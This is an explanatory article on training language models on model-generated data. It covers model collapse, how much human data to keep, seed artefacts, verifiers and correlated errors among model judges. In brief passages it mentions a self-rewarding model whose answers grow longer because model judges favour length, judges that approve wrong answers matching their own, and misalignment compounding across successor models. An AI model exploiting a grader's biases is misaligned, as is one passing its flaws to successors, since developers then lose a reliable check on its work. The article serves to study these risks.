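# Recursive self-improvement through training on model-generated data: risks for interpretability, alignment and error correction

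## How models come to be trained on the output of other models

Large language models are computer programs that produce text by predicting it piece by piece. Developers trained the early ones almost entirely on human writing, such as web pages, books, code and sample answers from paid annotators. They now also train models on the output of other models, usually called model-generated data or synthetic data. An existing model rewrites web pages, solves problems, writes out its reasoning or rates answers. A new model learns from the results and can then generate training data for the next one.

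Training models on the output of other models is cheap and often works, but it worries people who study AI safety for three reasons. A model that learned to reason from another model's writing may produce reasoning that people find harder to trace. Its values may drift a little further from what the developer intended with each model in the chain. And a fault in the data becomes harder to correct once several later models have learned from it.

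### How a language model learns

A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. It takes in text split into tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. Training adjusts the weights to make these probabilities more accurate.

Pretraining comes first and uses by far the most text. At each position in trillions of tokens, the training program takes the probability p that the network assigned to the token that came next and computes −log p. A probability of one half gives 0.69, and a probability of one hundredth gives 4.6. The average of these values is the loss, and the program shifts every weight slightly to lower it. Researchers often convert the loss into perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. A perplexity of 10 means that the network's predictions are,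 on average, as uncertain as a choice among ten equally likely tokens. Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes the loss in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) as a measure of how well a raw pretrained model compresses the information in text.

A pretrained model can continue any document, but it does not reliably do what a user wants. Supervised fine-tuning corrects much of this by applying the same training procedure as pretraining to a far smaller set of texts, which pair requests with good answers for the model to imitate.

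In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts at a task, called rollouts, instead of learning from supplied answers. Each rollout is given a score, which may come from people, another model, or a program that runs the model's code or checks a numerical answer. The training program then raises the probability of the tokens in high-scoring rollouts and lowers it for the tokens in low-scoring ones. According to Kaplan, this stage teaches models to solve science problems and write code, and also to be helpful, honest and harmless. A flaw in the scoring can therefore affect either a model's skills or its conduct.

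### Where model-written text enters

Generated data can enter at each of these stages. Before pretraining, a developer may have a model rewrite web text, for example by turning a muddled forum thread into a clear explanation or a list of questions and answers. Developers also collect some model-written text unintentionally, because the web now contains a good deal of it. For fine-tuning, models write worked solutions. The developer may also train the new model on a stronger model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before its answer, so that the new model learns to imitate the steps as well as the result. In reinforcement learning, ratings from models stand in for human judgement. The model also trains on its own attempts at a task, called rollouts, so only the task and the score need to come from elsewhere.

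The model that writes the training data is the teacher, and the model that trains on it is the student. Distillation means training a student to imitate a teacher's outputs or its word-by-word probabilities. If the teacher writes "The capital of Australia is Canberra", a student that sees only the sentence learns to make "Canberra" more likely. If the student sees the probabilities, it may also learn that the teacher put 4% on "Sydney" and 1% on "Melbourne", so each token carries far more information about the teacher. Training on probabilities commonly minimises the sum, over all possible next tokens, of p log(p/q), where p is the teacher's probability for a token and q is the student's. The sum is zero only when the two models' probabilities are identical.

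In self-distillation, the same model is both teacher and student, but the teacher gets extra context the student does not see. For instance, a model might solve a problem with the correct answer in its prompt, then train to produce the same solution when the prompt omits the answer.

### One round, worked through

For example, a developer might have a maths model write eight solutions to each of 1,000 problems, 8,000 in all. A small program compares the last line of each solution with an answer key and accepts the 2,400 that match. The developer trains on those 2,400 and gets a somewhat better maths model.

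This pass of generating data, selecting it and training on it is one round. The program that accepted or rejected the solutions is the verifier, though a person or another model could also do this job. The model that wrote the solutions is generation zero, and the model produced by the round is generation one. Generation one can attempt the problems again, perhaps with harder ones added, and its accepted solutions are used to train generation two. A lineage is a chain of models in which each writes training data for the next.

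People contributed only the problems and the answer key to this round. The outside signal is information that comes from anything other than the models in the lineage, such as human data, a proof checker or a real measurement. Here it consists of the problems and a single yes or no per attempt. The verifier checked only the final number in each of the 2,400 model-written solutions, not the reasoning. If the developer discarded the key and had generation zero grade its own work, the outside signal would shrink to the text of the problems.

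### Who teaches whom

In the simplest case, a stronger model generates training data for a weaker one. In January 2025, for example, the Chinese company DeepSeek fine-tuned several smaller models on about 800,000 samples it had prepared with its reasoning model R1. The smaller models improved a great deal, but R1 already had the ability they gained, and the process did not improve on the best model available.

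Researchers can also train a model on its own output. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, ran a loop much like the maths example, using a model with 6 billion parameters (weights). The model wrote a short rationale and an answer to each question, and the researchers kept the rationales that led to correct answers. Where the model failed, they showed it the right answer, had it write a rationale for that answer, and kept the new rationale with the hint removed. They then fine-tuned the original model on everything they had kept, and repeated the loop. On a test of common-sense questions, the resulting model scored 72.5%, against 60% when they fine-tuned it on the answers alone. A model about thirty times larger, also fine-tuned on the answers alone, scored 73%.

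STaR needed an answer key, but *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan and colleagues, 2024) removed that requirement. A 70-billion-parameter model, first fine-tuned on human-written examples, wrote several responses to each prompt and graded them itself on a five-point scale. It was then trained to prefer its best response to its worst. Over successive rounds, its win rate against GPT-4 Turbo, then a leading model, rose from about 10% to about 20%. However, a model also judged these comparisons, and the answers grew much longer over the rounds. Model judges are known to rate longer answers more highly, so the result is weaker evidence of real improvement than a rise in correct answers would be.

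Most of what follows concerns cases where a developer trains a more capable successor on data that an older model, its predecessor, wrote. The successor is usually a new network, often larger or with better pretraining. It can surpass its predecessor because the developer trains it on selected outputs rather than typical ones. Suppose the predecessor solves a certain kind of problem one time in ten. In 32 independent tries, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.9³², or about 97%. A verifier picks out the success, and the successor trains only on that. The successor can then learn to solve on the first attempt problems that its predecessor solved only after many.

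The gain therefore comes from search and selection, which both depend on answers being easier to check than to find. More attempts produce nothing to learn from if the predecessor never succeeds, and selection adds nothing or does harm if the verifier cannot tell good work from bad. With too little outside signal, repeated rounds can end in model collapse, a loss of diversity and accuracy.

### Recursive self-improvement

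The statistician I. J. Good described the larger idea, now called recursive self-improvement, in the 1960s. Broadly, it means that an AI system helps to make a better system, which helps to make the next. He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided people could keep it under control (quoted in Scribner, 2026, *What "RSI" means*).

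Sources disagree about how much AI involvement counts as recursive self-improvement. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reserves the term for an AI system that can design and develop its own successor fully autonomously, and adds that "we are not there yet". Other companies count any feedback from AI into the improvement of models, according to *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026), an Associated Press explainer published by Fortune. In the same explainer, the computer scientist John Thickstun says a modest kind has gone on for years, since people use one generation of models to write code for the next. *When AI Builds AI*, a workshop report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, instead uses "AI R&D automation" for any use of AI that speeds up AI research and development.

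Pu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models*, draw the line somewhere else. They separate three things that can change from one cycle t to the next: the policy h, meaning the model together with its prompts and tools; the choices B that govern how the policy learns, including the rules for selecting data; and the procedure U that revises those choices. Slightly simplified:

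hₜ₊₁ = A(Bₜ, hₜ, Eₜ₊₁)

(Bₜ₊₁, Uₜ₊₁) = Uₜ(Bₜ, hₜ₊₁, Fₜ₊₁)

A is the learning process, E is new experience, and F is feedback on how the system and its earlier changes performed. Pu and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that keeps submitting untested patches. If the agent adds "run the tests first" to its own instructions, h changes. If it alters the rule that picks its training examples so that more of them show this mistake being corrected, B changes. U changes only if the agent also revises how it arrives at such rules and keeps using the revised method. They use the term "recursive self-improvement" only when U changes.

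The maths lineage does not qualify by that test, because people fixed the rule "keep the correct solutions" at the outset and only h changes. It does qualify by the broad definition, since each generation helps to make a better one. The broad definition is more useful for the three worries because none of them requires autonomy. A teacher's habits can reach its student through the data even if people run every step and the selection rule never changes. Anthropic's essay raises the same prospect for its strict kind of self-improvement, saying that rare misalignment in today's models could compound as models build their successors.

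Generating training data is only one way AI systems can contribute to recursive self-improvement. They also write research code, run experiments and help design chips, and nearly all the public statistics are about these other kinds of work.

### How much of the work, and how much of the data

As of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from low single digits before February 2025. The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though the company says this almost certainly overstates the true productivity gain.

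In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed tracking how much AI research and development AI itself performs. ABC News' *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version* (2026) reported that Claude led 26% of that work at the company in August, meaning that it could complete most of a task from a high-level prompt under human supervision. In about 90% of the work, it did at least large chunks under close human direction. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from internal work records, Claude investigated how people and AI carried them out, and a separate Claude model graded the degree of automation. The figures are therefore a Claude model's ratings of Claude's part in the work. The share that Claude led had been under 1% in February, and none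 of the tasks measured in August was fully autonomous.

*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, is the only close study by outsiders. After 11 weeks of work, METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice the earlier pace, according to the summary by Lorica (2026) in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on the analysis of the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so readers cannot check the reasoning.

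None of these figures measures training data. A training program can run entirely on human text or entirely on a model's output, whether Claude or engineers wrote it. A figure of a quarter for research tasks led by AI is therefore compatible with almost any share of generated data in the next model's training set.

Developers have to disclose very little about that share. Since January 2026, a California law, AB 2013, has required them to publish a summary of their training data. The summary must state whether they used any synthetic data, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *California's AB 2013 Requires Generative AI Data Disclosure by January 1, 2026*, but the law specifies no penalty for failing to disclose. Another firm, Davis+Gilbert, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all published some disclosure. A third firm, Goodwin (2026), describes OpenAI's as a short summary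 that touches on each of the law's 12 categories, and Anthropic's as more structured.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), an annual scoring of AI developers' openness by researchers at Stanford and elsewhere, found that the average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. It also found that training data was among the subjects on which companies disclosed least. A developer can have models write 1% of its training text or 90% of it and, in either case, truthfully answer yes to California's question. The answer would also be the same if the text came from one earlier model or from a lineage several generations long.

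## How much human data to keep in the mix

A developer can train the next model on generated text alone, add that text to the existing human text, or mix the two in a fixed proportion. The main reason to keep human text is the risk of model collapse. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) described an early stage, in which successive models lose rare cases, and a late stage, in which their output bears little resemblance to the original data and often varies much less.

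### How rare cases disappear

Suppose that one in every 1,000 documents in a human corpus describes a rare drug reaction. A model learns the corpus perfectly and writes 1,000 new documents. The chance that none of them mentions the reaction is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. In that case, a second model trained only on the new documents can't learn about the reaction, and won't include it in the documents it writes for a third. The chance that the reaction has disappeared rises to about 53% after two rounds and 63% after three. These figures are nearly the same for a case that appears once in a billion documents if each model writes a billion.

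Sometimes, by chance, the generated set instead contains two or three mentions of the case. The case is then safer for a while, but it can still disappear in a later round, and once gone it cannot return. Shumailov and colleagues prove that if this process runs long enough, only one outcome survives. The chance that a given outcome survives equals its share of the original data, so the survivor is usually a common outcome. Real language models seldom assign a probability of exactly zero, so they may still produce a lost case occasionally.

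Sampling settings can speed up the loss of minority answers. Developers often lower the temperature, which makes likely tokens even likelier. At a temperature of 0.5, the sampler squares each probability and rescales the results to add up to one. If a model gives 90% to a majority answer and 10% to a minority answer, it will produce the minority answer 1.2% of the time. A student model that learns those proportions and generates text at the same setting will produce it 0.015% of the time.

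Shumailov and colleagues attribute collapse to three kinds of error. The first is sampling error, which comes from finite samples, as in the drug example. The second comes from the limits of the model class. For instance, a single bell curve fitted to two separate clusters will put much of its probability in the empty space between them. The third comes from optimisation, because a training procedure can favour some solutions over others even with unlimited data. The last two kinds can add things that were never in the data, so a collapsing lineage may produce strange text as well as repetitive text.

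### The size of the loss in a simple case

For a bell curve, or Gaussian distribution, one can calculate the sampling error exactly. Draw n numbers from a Gaussian with variance σ², and fit a new Gaussian to them by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the mean and variance that make the sample most probable. The fitted variance is the average squared distance of the numbers from their own mean. Since the numbers lie closer to their own mean than to the true one, this variance comes out slightly too small, at (1 − 1/n)σ² on average. Now draw n numbers from the fitted curve and repeat. After t rounds,

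expected variance = (1 − 1/n)ᵗ σ²

With n = 100, about 37% of the variance is left after 100 rounds. With n = 1,000, about 90% is left. The mean also drifts from its true value, and on average its squared error equals the variance lost.

Statisticians usually correct for the shrinkage by dividing by n − 1 instead of n. This keeps the expected variance constant, but Shumailov and colleagues prove that the actual variance still falls to zero with probability one. Most chains become narrow, while a few become wide enough to hold the average up. Similarly, if a gambler's stake rises or falls by half on each toss of a fair coin, the expected stake never changes, but one win and one loss leave only 75% of the original stake.

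### Replacing, accumulating and sampling

In all of these examples, each model trains only on its predecessor's output, which researchers call replacing the data. Shumailov and colleagues tried this on a language model with 125 million parameters, which they fine-tuned on Wikipedia articles and then on its own continuations of those articles. The first model had a perplexity of 34 on real text, and training on generated text raised the perplexity of later models by 20 to 28 points. When the researchers mixed in a random 10% of the original data each round, performance declined only slightly. They generated the text with beam search, which looks for the most probable continuation, so it probably left out more rare wording than text from ordinary sampling would have.

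Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared replacing data with accumulating it, which means training each model on the original data plus everything that earlier models generated. They worked out the difference for linear regression, where a model predicts a number from d input features. Each round adds T examples, and the previous model supplies the answers, with random noise of variance σ². If E = σ²d/(T − d − 1) is the error after the first round, the error after t rounds is

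replacing: E × t

accumulating: E × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/t²), which is always less than E × π²/6

After ten rounds, replacing the data each round gives ten times the first-round error, while accumulating it gives about 1.55 times. With more rounds, the error from accumulating approaches a limit of π²/6, or about 1.64, times the first-round error. Accumulating works better because the data from round t makes up only 1/t of the training set when a model learns from it. Its noise therefore shifts the model by only 1/t as much, which adds only 1/t² as much squared error.

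Gerstgrasser and colleagues saw the same pattern in small language models trained on children's stories. The loss on test stories rose when generated stories replaced the earlier data, and stayed level or fell when they were added to it. The larger training set did not explain the difference, because quality still fell, though more slowly, with an equally large set of purely generated stories. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the "real" stories, so the experiment shows the value of keeping the original data, whether or not people wrote it. Accumulating data protected a model that generated pictures of faces less well. Its error still rose slowly, and it seemed to stop drawing glasses and accessories, though it still varied broad features such as gender.

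Accumulating data makes each round of training more expensive than the last. A developer with a fixed budget can instead draw a sample of constant size from the growing pool. Vu, Reeves and Wenger (2026), in *What Happens When Generative AI Models Train Recursively on Each Other's Outputs?*, consider this the most realistic of the three policies. They cite documentation for the Llama, GPT and Phi models, which shows developers reusing old datasets and adding new ones, although companies have published few details since 2023. If each round adds as much generated text as there was human text at the start, human text makes up half of a random sample after one round and one eleventh after ten. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, report that test loss seems to level off under this policy, but that nobody had proved it must.

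### What share of human data is enough

Several results from 2026 relate the outcome to the share of fresh human data in each round, usually written α. In *Can Generative Artificial Intelligence Survive Data Contamination?*, Wang, Niu and Li (2026) study a developer who adds fresh real data and newly generated data every round and keeps everything. They prove that the models approach the true distribution, with an error that shrinks at least as fast as the slower of t^(−α) and t^(−p), where t is the number of rounds and p describes how fast the same kind of model improves with purely real data. For a model with p = 0.5, a real share above one half guarantees that the error halves each time the number of rounds quadruples. With a real share of 10%, halving the error can take 1,024 times as many rounds. If the real data is biased, the models converge on the bias.

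The share of fresh data also determines how quickly old errors fade over successive rounds of training. Khelifa, Turner and Venkataramanan (2026), in *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models*, analyse diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise. They find that when the error in each round is small, an error made m rounds ago keeps (1 − α)^(2m) of its original weight, where α is the share of fresh data. With 10% fresh data, an error from five rounds ago keeps 35% of its weight, and with 50% it keeps 0.1%. In their 20-round experiment on artificial data, the output stayed stable with 90% fresh data, spread out somewhat with 50%, and scattered badly with 10%.

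Better learning would not remove the problem entirely. In *Recursively Trained Diffusion Models* (2026), the same researchers assume that every model learns its training data perfectly. Even then, diffusion models leave a little noise in their output, because developers stop the noise removal slightly early to keep the calculation stable. Over repeated rounds of training, this noise blurs fine structure first and broad structure later. Stopping closer to the end in each new round prevents the blurring from compounding.

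Dohmatob and colleagues proved a less encouraging result, which they call strong model collapse. *Context Collapse* (2026) reports that they showed as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows. This is compatible with Gerstgrasser and colleagues' bound, which limits the error but does not make it fall to zero. These studies do not give a percentage of human data that is safe in general. The safe percentage depends on how good the generated data is, how many rounds the developer plans, and whether the aim is to avoid getting worse or to keep getting better.

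### Repeated self-training in larger models

Most experiments on collapse use very small models, but *Demystifying Mixed Outcomes of Self-Training* (Nakamura, Kiyomaru and colleagues, 2026) used the 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter versions of OLMo-2, a family of open models that perform well on ordinary benchmarks. In each of three rounds, the current model generated a billion tokens and was then pretrained further on them. Each generated text began with 0, 3 or 64 tokens from the original training corpus.

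The average score on six benchmarks fell from 59.9 to between 58.4 and 59.0 for the smaller model, and from 65.3 to between 63.1 and 63.6 for the larger one. To check the training procedure, the researchers also ran it for one round on a billion tokens from one of the original corpora. The smaller model improved to 60.6 and the larger one stayed at 65.3, so the generated text probably caused the drop. Selecting texts by perplexity did not help.

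Nakamura and colleagues attribute the decline to poor quality, not lost diversity. When GPT-4o compared the smaller model's unprompted texts with texts from the original corpus, it rated the generated ones better 10.8% of the time in the first round and 1.4% in the third. Their diversity score showed no consistent relation to the benchmark results, but it is based on the average similarity between texts and would hardly change if a few rare subjects disappeared. The benchmark declines are also small, at one or two points over three rounds. The study is better evidence that a model does not improve by training on its own unselected text than that such training ruins it. Methods such as STaR, which did produce gains, used an answer key as an outside signal.

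### Losses caused by reused random numbers

Some fast collapses may have a more mundane cause in the random numbers used to generate text. A text-generating program uses random numbers to choose each token, and a number called the seed determines which random numbers it gets. *Break Step* (Liu and Han, 2026) examined vLLM, a program for running language models. For each position in a text, vLLM draws one random number for every token in the vocabulary and picks the token with the highest ratio of probability to random number.

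If a developer sends a batch of requests with a single seed, every request gets the same random numbers at the same positions. A token with a very small random number at position 12 will therefore appear there in many unrelated texts. Training on these texts makes the token more probable. If the next round uses the same seed, the token has the same advantage again and is chosen even more often.

Liu and Han had models continue 4,200 passages from Wikipedia, kept 2,100 of the results, fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model on them, and repeated this for three rounds. The table gives their results for StableLM-2-1.6B, which has 1.6 billion parameters. At the start, at least 98% of the four-word sequences in its output were unique.

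| Seeds | Unique four-word sequences after three rounds |
|---|---|
| One for the whole batch, reused every round | 15.2% |
| One for the whole batch, changed every round | 95.5% |
| One per request, reused every round | 99.8% |
| One per request, changed every round | 99.9% |

With the shared and reused seed, one phrase ended up in every text. When Liu and Han gave the final model a separate seed for each request, the phrase still appeared in 46% of its texts, so the damage was also in the weights. Seven models from five families lost diversity in the same way. The models were small (1 to 4 billion parameters), and most settings had only one run. The effect did not appear at a temperature of 0.7.

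Liu and Han found signs of the same fault in data released by Kazdan and colleagues, who introduced the policy of drawing fixed-size samples from an accumulated pool. In one round of that data, three quarters of the entries were texts that each appeared 54 to 60 times. Liu and Han do not say how much the repetition affected the published conclusions, but it is a reason to check the seeds before concluding that recursive training always causes a rapid loss of diversity.

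Even with separate seeds, three models became incoherent within three rounds, and by the end 93% of one model's texts contained long runs of symbols. Each piece of nonsense was different, so the output still scored as diverse by the count of unique sequences, but perplexity under an outside model revealed the problem.

### When one model writes most of the data

The generated text in a training set often comes from several models, some of which contribute far more than others. Liu and Han (2026), in *A Dominant Supplier Slows Recursive Drift More Than It Steers It*, tested whether a dominant model makes the others' style more like its own. In each of five rounds, eight models with 1 to 3 billion parameters generated a shared pool of 2,100 texts, and the researchers fine-tuned the original version of every model on the whole pool. Microsoft's Phi-2, one of the eight, generated 12.5%, 28%,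 50% or 90% of the pool.

All eight models drifted in the same direction. When each model wrote an equal share of the pool, the rate of common function words such as "the" and "of" fell from 211 to 78 per thousand words, but the models did not start to repeat themselves. No share of Phi-2 text brought the other models closer to Phi-2 than equal shares did. When Phi-2 wrote 90% of the pool, the main effect was to slow the drift, leaving the group about two and a half rounds behind where it was with equal shares. Phi-2 itself drifted slowly in this case, so it kept filling the pool with text typical of an earlier round. When Qwen3-1.7B wrote half the pool, the group's drift did not slow.

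Human text also slowed the drift. Replacing a quarter of all the texts with human ones reduced the drift by 20% compared with the pool in which Phi-2 wrote half, and replacing half reduced it by 42%, in one run of each. The direction of the drift came from the sampling settings, which penalised words that a text had already used, and texts repeat function words most. Without the penalties, the models used more function words over time and began to repeat themselves.

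Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, found that collapse was faster with fewer models, but they divided a corpus among models that each trained only on their own part, so fewer models meant fewer independent sources. Wu, Zhou and Su (2026), in *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?*, prove more generally that collapse depends on which models train on which others' output. A student can train entirely on generated text without collapsing if its teacher draws only on stable sources, so ordinary distillation from one well-grounded teacher carries less risk than a long chain of models each trained on the previous one's output.

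### The objection that no developer works this way

Schaeffer and colleagues think the danger has been exaggerated. They found eight different definitions of model collapse in 28 papers, and many of the most alarming results assumed that developers throw away all earlier data after each round, which they don't do in practice. Even if a developer did this, complete collapse could take a very long time. In the simple case where each model copies the proportions in its sample, the expected number of rounds before collapse grows with the size of the dataset multiplied by its entropy, a measure of its variety. For a dataset as large as the public web, that would be trillions of rounds.

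This is a good answer to the claim that generated text will make future models useless, but it does less to address the loss of rare cases, which Schaeffer and colleagues themselves expect to continue at an unknown rate. In the same simple case, anything that appears only once has a 37% chance of disappearing in the first round, however long complete collapse would take. The reassuring proofs about accumulating data concern average error, and as of early 2025 Schaeffer and colleagues knew of no work connecting the other forms of collapse to the way data accumulates.

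Their argument is also about pretraining on web text. Fine-tuning sets are much smaller, and a developer may well replace them each round. The earlier maths lineage replaced its set each round and never used human-written solutions.

### Why lost rare cases matter for safety

A model's conduct often matters most in unusual situations. A user may hint at an emergency without naming it, or a coding agent may discover that following its instructions would delete the only backup. Like rare drug reactions, such cases can easily be missing from a generated dataset.

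Average scores would hardly show the damage to rare cases. If rare cases make up one in 1,000 test items and the loss on them triples from 3 to 9, the average loss rises by only 0.006. Minority views are vulnerable for the same reason, and low-temperature sampling removes them even faster. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) cites the argument that collapse may affect speakers of languages with little text online, and marginalised communities, earlier and more severely.

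Counting examples by category can also hide losses within a category. Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026), in *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*, trained small image generators on mixtures of real and generated pictures of clothing. After six rounds, a classifier still labelled more than a fifth of the images as bags, but the most typical bags had fallen to 57% of their original share. Noise in the generated data had pushed other items into the bag category and scattered the real bags. A safety dataset could similarly keep its number of "refusals" while borderline examples replaced the clear and well-judged ones. This is an inference from the mechanism, since none of these experiments tracked safety-related cases over successive generations of models.

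### Choices and warning signs

The simplest precaution is to keep the original human data and use it in every round. A developer can check whether this is enough by setting aside human examples of rare but important cases before the first round and measuring the loss on each group separately. A rise in loss on any group is a warning, even if the average stays flat.

A developer limited to a fixed-size sample can reserve a quota for human text, and a larger one for rare cases, instead of drawing at random. A random draw may miss a case entirely if its expected count is low. If a draw would contain three examples of a case on average, there is a 5% chance it will contain none.

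Adding fresh human data each round protects more, but such data is hard to get from the web. Liu and Han cite an industry study of 900,000 English web pages first found in April 2025, in which a detector flagged 74.2% as containing some AI-generated text. Detectors make mistakes, but a rising share of flagged pages in supposedly human data suggests that the data carries less information from outside the model. Commissioned writing or records from before the spread of chatbots would avoid much of this problem, but commissioned writing costs more and the records are less current.

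The developer also has to choose the seeds, temperature and models used to generate the synthetic text. Each request should have its own seed, and unrelated texts that open with the same words suggest a problem. Using several models adds variety, but comparing their outputs with one another is a poor test for drift, because the eight models in Liu and Han's experiment moved together. A fixed sample of human text is a better reference, and a steady change in word frequencies or perplexity relative to it is a reason to stop and inspect the data.

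## What checks the generated data

Keeping human text in the training data protects rare cases, but it does not make the generated text accurate. The verifier checks for accuracy, which is much easier in some subjects than in others. AlphaZero, a game-playing program that DeepMind introduced in 2017, beat the best existing programs at chess, shogi and Go after training only on games against itself. A simple program could apply the rules to determine whether each game was a win, a loss or a draw. When AlphaZero's network overrated a position, it tended to lose games from that position, and training on the results corrected the error.

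For free text, no program can use fixed rules to check whether, for example, an essay correctly explains the causes of a war. If a model has learned a wrong date and grades its own history essays, it will tend to approve essays with that date. Training on them entrenches the mistake, while the model's scores can keep rising.

### What a filter does to the data

Suppose a model writes 10,000 answers and 60% are right. A verifier that accepts 95% of the right answers and 20% of the wrong ones lets through 5,700 right answers and 800 wrong ones, so 88% of the accepted data is right. A second verifier, which shares many of the model's mistakes, also accepts 95% of the right answers but accepts 80% of the wrong ones, or 3,200. Only 64% of the data it accepts is right, slightly more than the 60% without a verifier.

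A filter multiplies the odds that an answer is right by the ratio of its acceptance rate for right answers to its acceptance rate for wrong ones. The odds start at 1.5 to 1. The better verifier multiplies them by 95/20, or 4.75, and the worse one by 95/80, or about 1.2. Rejecting wrong answers matters far more here than keeping right ones, because even if the worse verifier accepted every right answer, its data would be only 65% right.

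In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) call the improvement "verifier gain", meaning the share of right answers after filtering minus the share before. It is 28 points for the better verifier and 4 for the worse one. Across 144 pairings of generators and verifiers, verifier gain predicted how much a generator improved when it kept trying until the verifier accepted an answer. A verifier's accuracy is a poorer guide, because if a generator is right 90% of the time, a verifier that accepts everything is 90% accurate but filters out no wrong answers.

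The effect of a second round depends on whether the verifier's mistakes are random. Suppose the student reproduces the 88% mixture exactly and the better verifier filters its answers. If the verifier accepts a random fifth of wrong answers each time, the share of right answers rises to 97%. If it always accepts the same wrong answers, the first round has already removed all the others, so the share stays at 88%.

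### When checking is easier than producing

Selection helps only when answers are easier to check than to find. To measure that advantage, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, define the generation-verification gap as

gap = J(f filtered by g) − J(f)

where f is the generator, g is the verifier and J is the average score of the answers. When the same model plays both parts, the gap is the most it can gain from a round of training on its own filtered answers, apart from side effects such as learning the required answer format.

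A finished sudoku grid is much easier to check than to fill in, so a model should gain a lot from filtering its own answers. Song and colleagues had models solve 288 small puzzles and grade their own attempts. The 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen-2 solved 9% of the puzzles, and filtering by its own grades raised this by 17 percentage points. The smaller versions gained nothing, apparently because they lacked the careful reasoning needed to check a grid.

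On trivia questions, even the largest version gained less than one point, although it answered 41% correctly. A model that never learned a fact has little to check an answer against. Across nine benchmarks, Lu and colleagues also found larger gains in mathematics and logic than in tests of knowledge.

In *The Future of Facts*, however, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) trained eight open models on invented facts, such as the cure for a fictional disease, and found that the models could recognise the right answer before they could produce it. This gap usually closed with more training. Davidson and colleagues gave the models ready-made answers, while Song and colleagues had models grade answers they had just written. Models are probably worse at rejecting wrong answers that they would generate themselves.

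A model can also keep accepting an outdated fact after it has learned the new one. When Davidson and colleagues trained the models on a new answer to an old question, the models began to give the new answer but accepted both the old and new answers when asked to check them. A developer who used such a model as a verifier could let outdated statements into the training set.

Davidson and colleagues also distinguish an aesthetic gap: a reader can recognise good prose without being able to write it. Models can also prefer a stronger model's writing to their own. But nobody can judge prose as objectively as they can check a Sudoku solution, so it is hard to tell whether a verifier's preferences are improving the writing or just making it more uniform.

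### Proof checkers, tests and measurements

Proof checkers are the most independent verifiers. The programming language Lean, for example, checks that every step of a proof follows from earlier ones, regardless of how persuasive the proof is or which model wrote it. But Lean cannot check whether the formal statement means what the mathematician intended, so a model's proof can pass even when someone has translated the statement wrongly. Checking a proof takes little computation, but translating the statement takes skill, and most questions outside mathematics and software have no formal version.

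Programmers can test code by running it and comparing the output with the expected result. This takes little effort once the tests exist, but tests cover only the cases that someone thought to include. In an experiment by Pu and colleagues on mini-swe-agent, a small coding agent, the project's own tests rejected only 25.3% of revisions that changed the program's behaviour. Test suites that a search program had optimised to catch such changes rejected 59.9%, but they also rejected 4.0% of harmless revisions. The answer key in the earlier maths example has a similar weakness because it checked only final numbers.

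A real measurement can settle questions that no proof or test can, such as whether a proposed material conducts electricity. But laboratory work is slow and expensive, and an instrument records only one aspect of what the developer cares about. A simulator is faster and cheaper, but its errors become part of the training signal.

### Human experts

People can judge qualities that no program measures, such as whether advice is wise or an explanation is clear. The main drawback is the time they need. If an expert spends five minutes on each solution, checking the 8,000 solutions in the earlier maths example would take 667 hours, or about 17 working weeks. In *Reckoning with the future; and a singularity story* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark writes that as Claude does more of the company's work, its staff increasingly form a "verification layer" that checks the results.

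Experts can estimate how much of the accepted data is right by checking a random sample. If they examine 200 accepted solutions and find 24 wrong, the developer can estimate that 88% of the accepted data is right, give or take about 5 percentage points. Checking the sample takes 17 hours, and it measures the verifier's performance without relying on another model.

People who check answers also make mistakes, especially when an answer is long and confidently written. Song and colleagues note that human ratings may offer little guidance in subjects where models already outperform people. Paying people to rate more answers would not solve that problem.

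### Models that judge other models

Model judges can grade millions of answers, including free text. Their weakness is that different models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models on a multiple-choice test. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Random choice among the three wrong options would give 33%. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and more answer options, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice.

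Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. One pair, from Google and the company Writer, gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two models. Choosing a judge from another company therefore helps less than one might expect.

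Kim and colleagues then used some of the models as judges, counting another model's answer as correct whenever it matched the judge's own. The judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, because a wrong answer counted as correct when the judge had made the same mistake. This effect was especially large for models from the judge's own company. The judges also underrated models more accurate than themselves.

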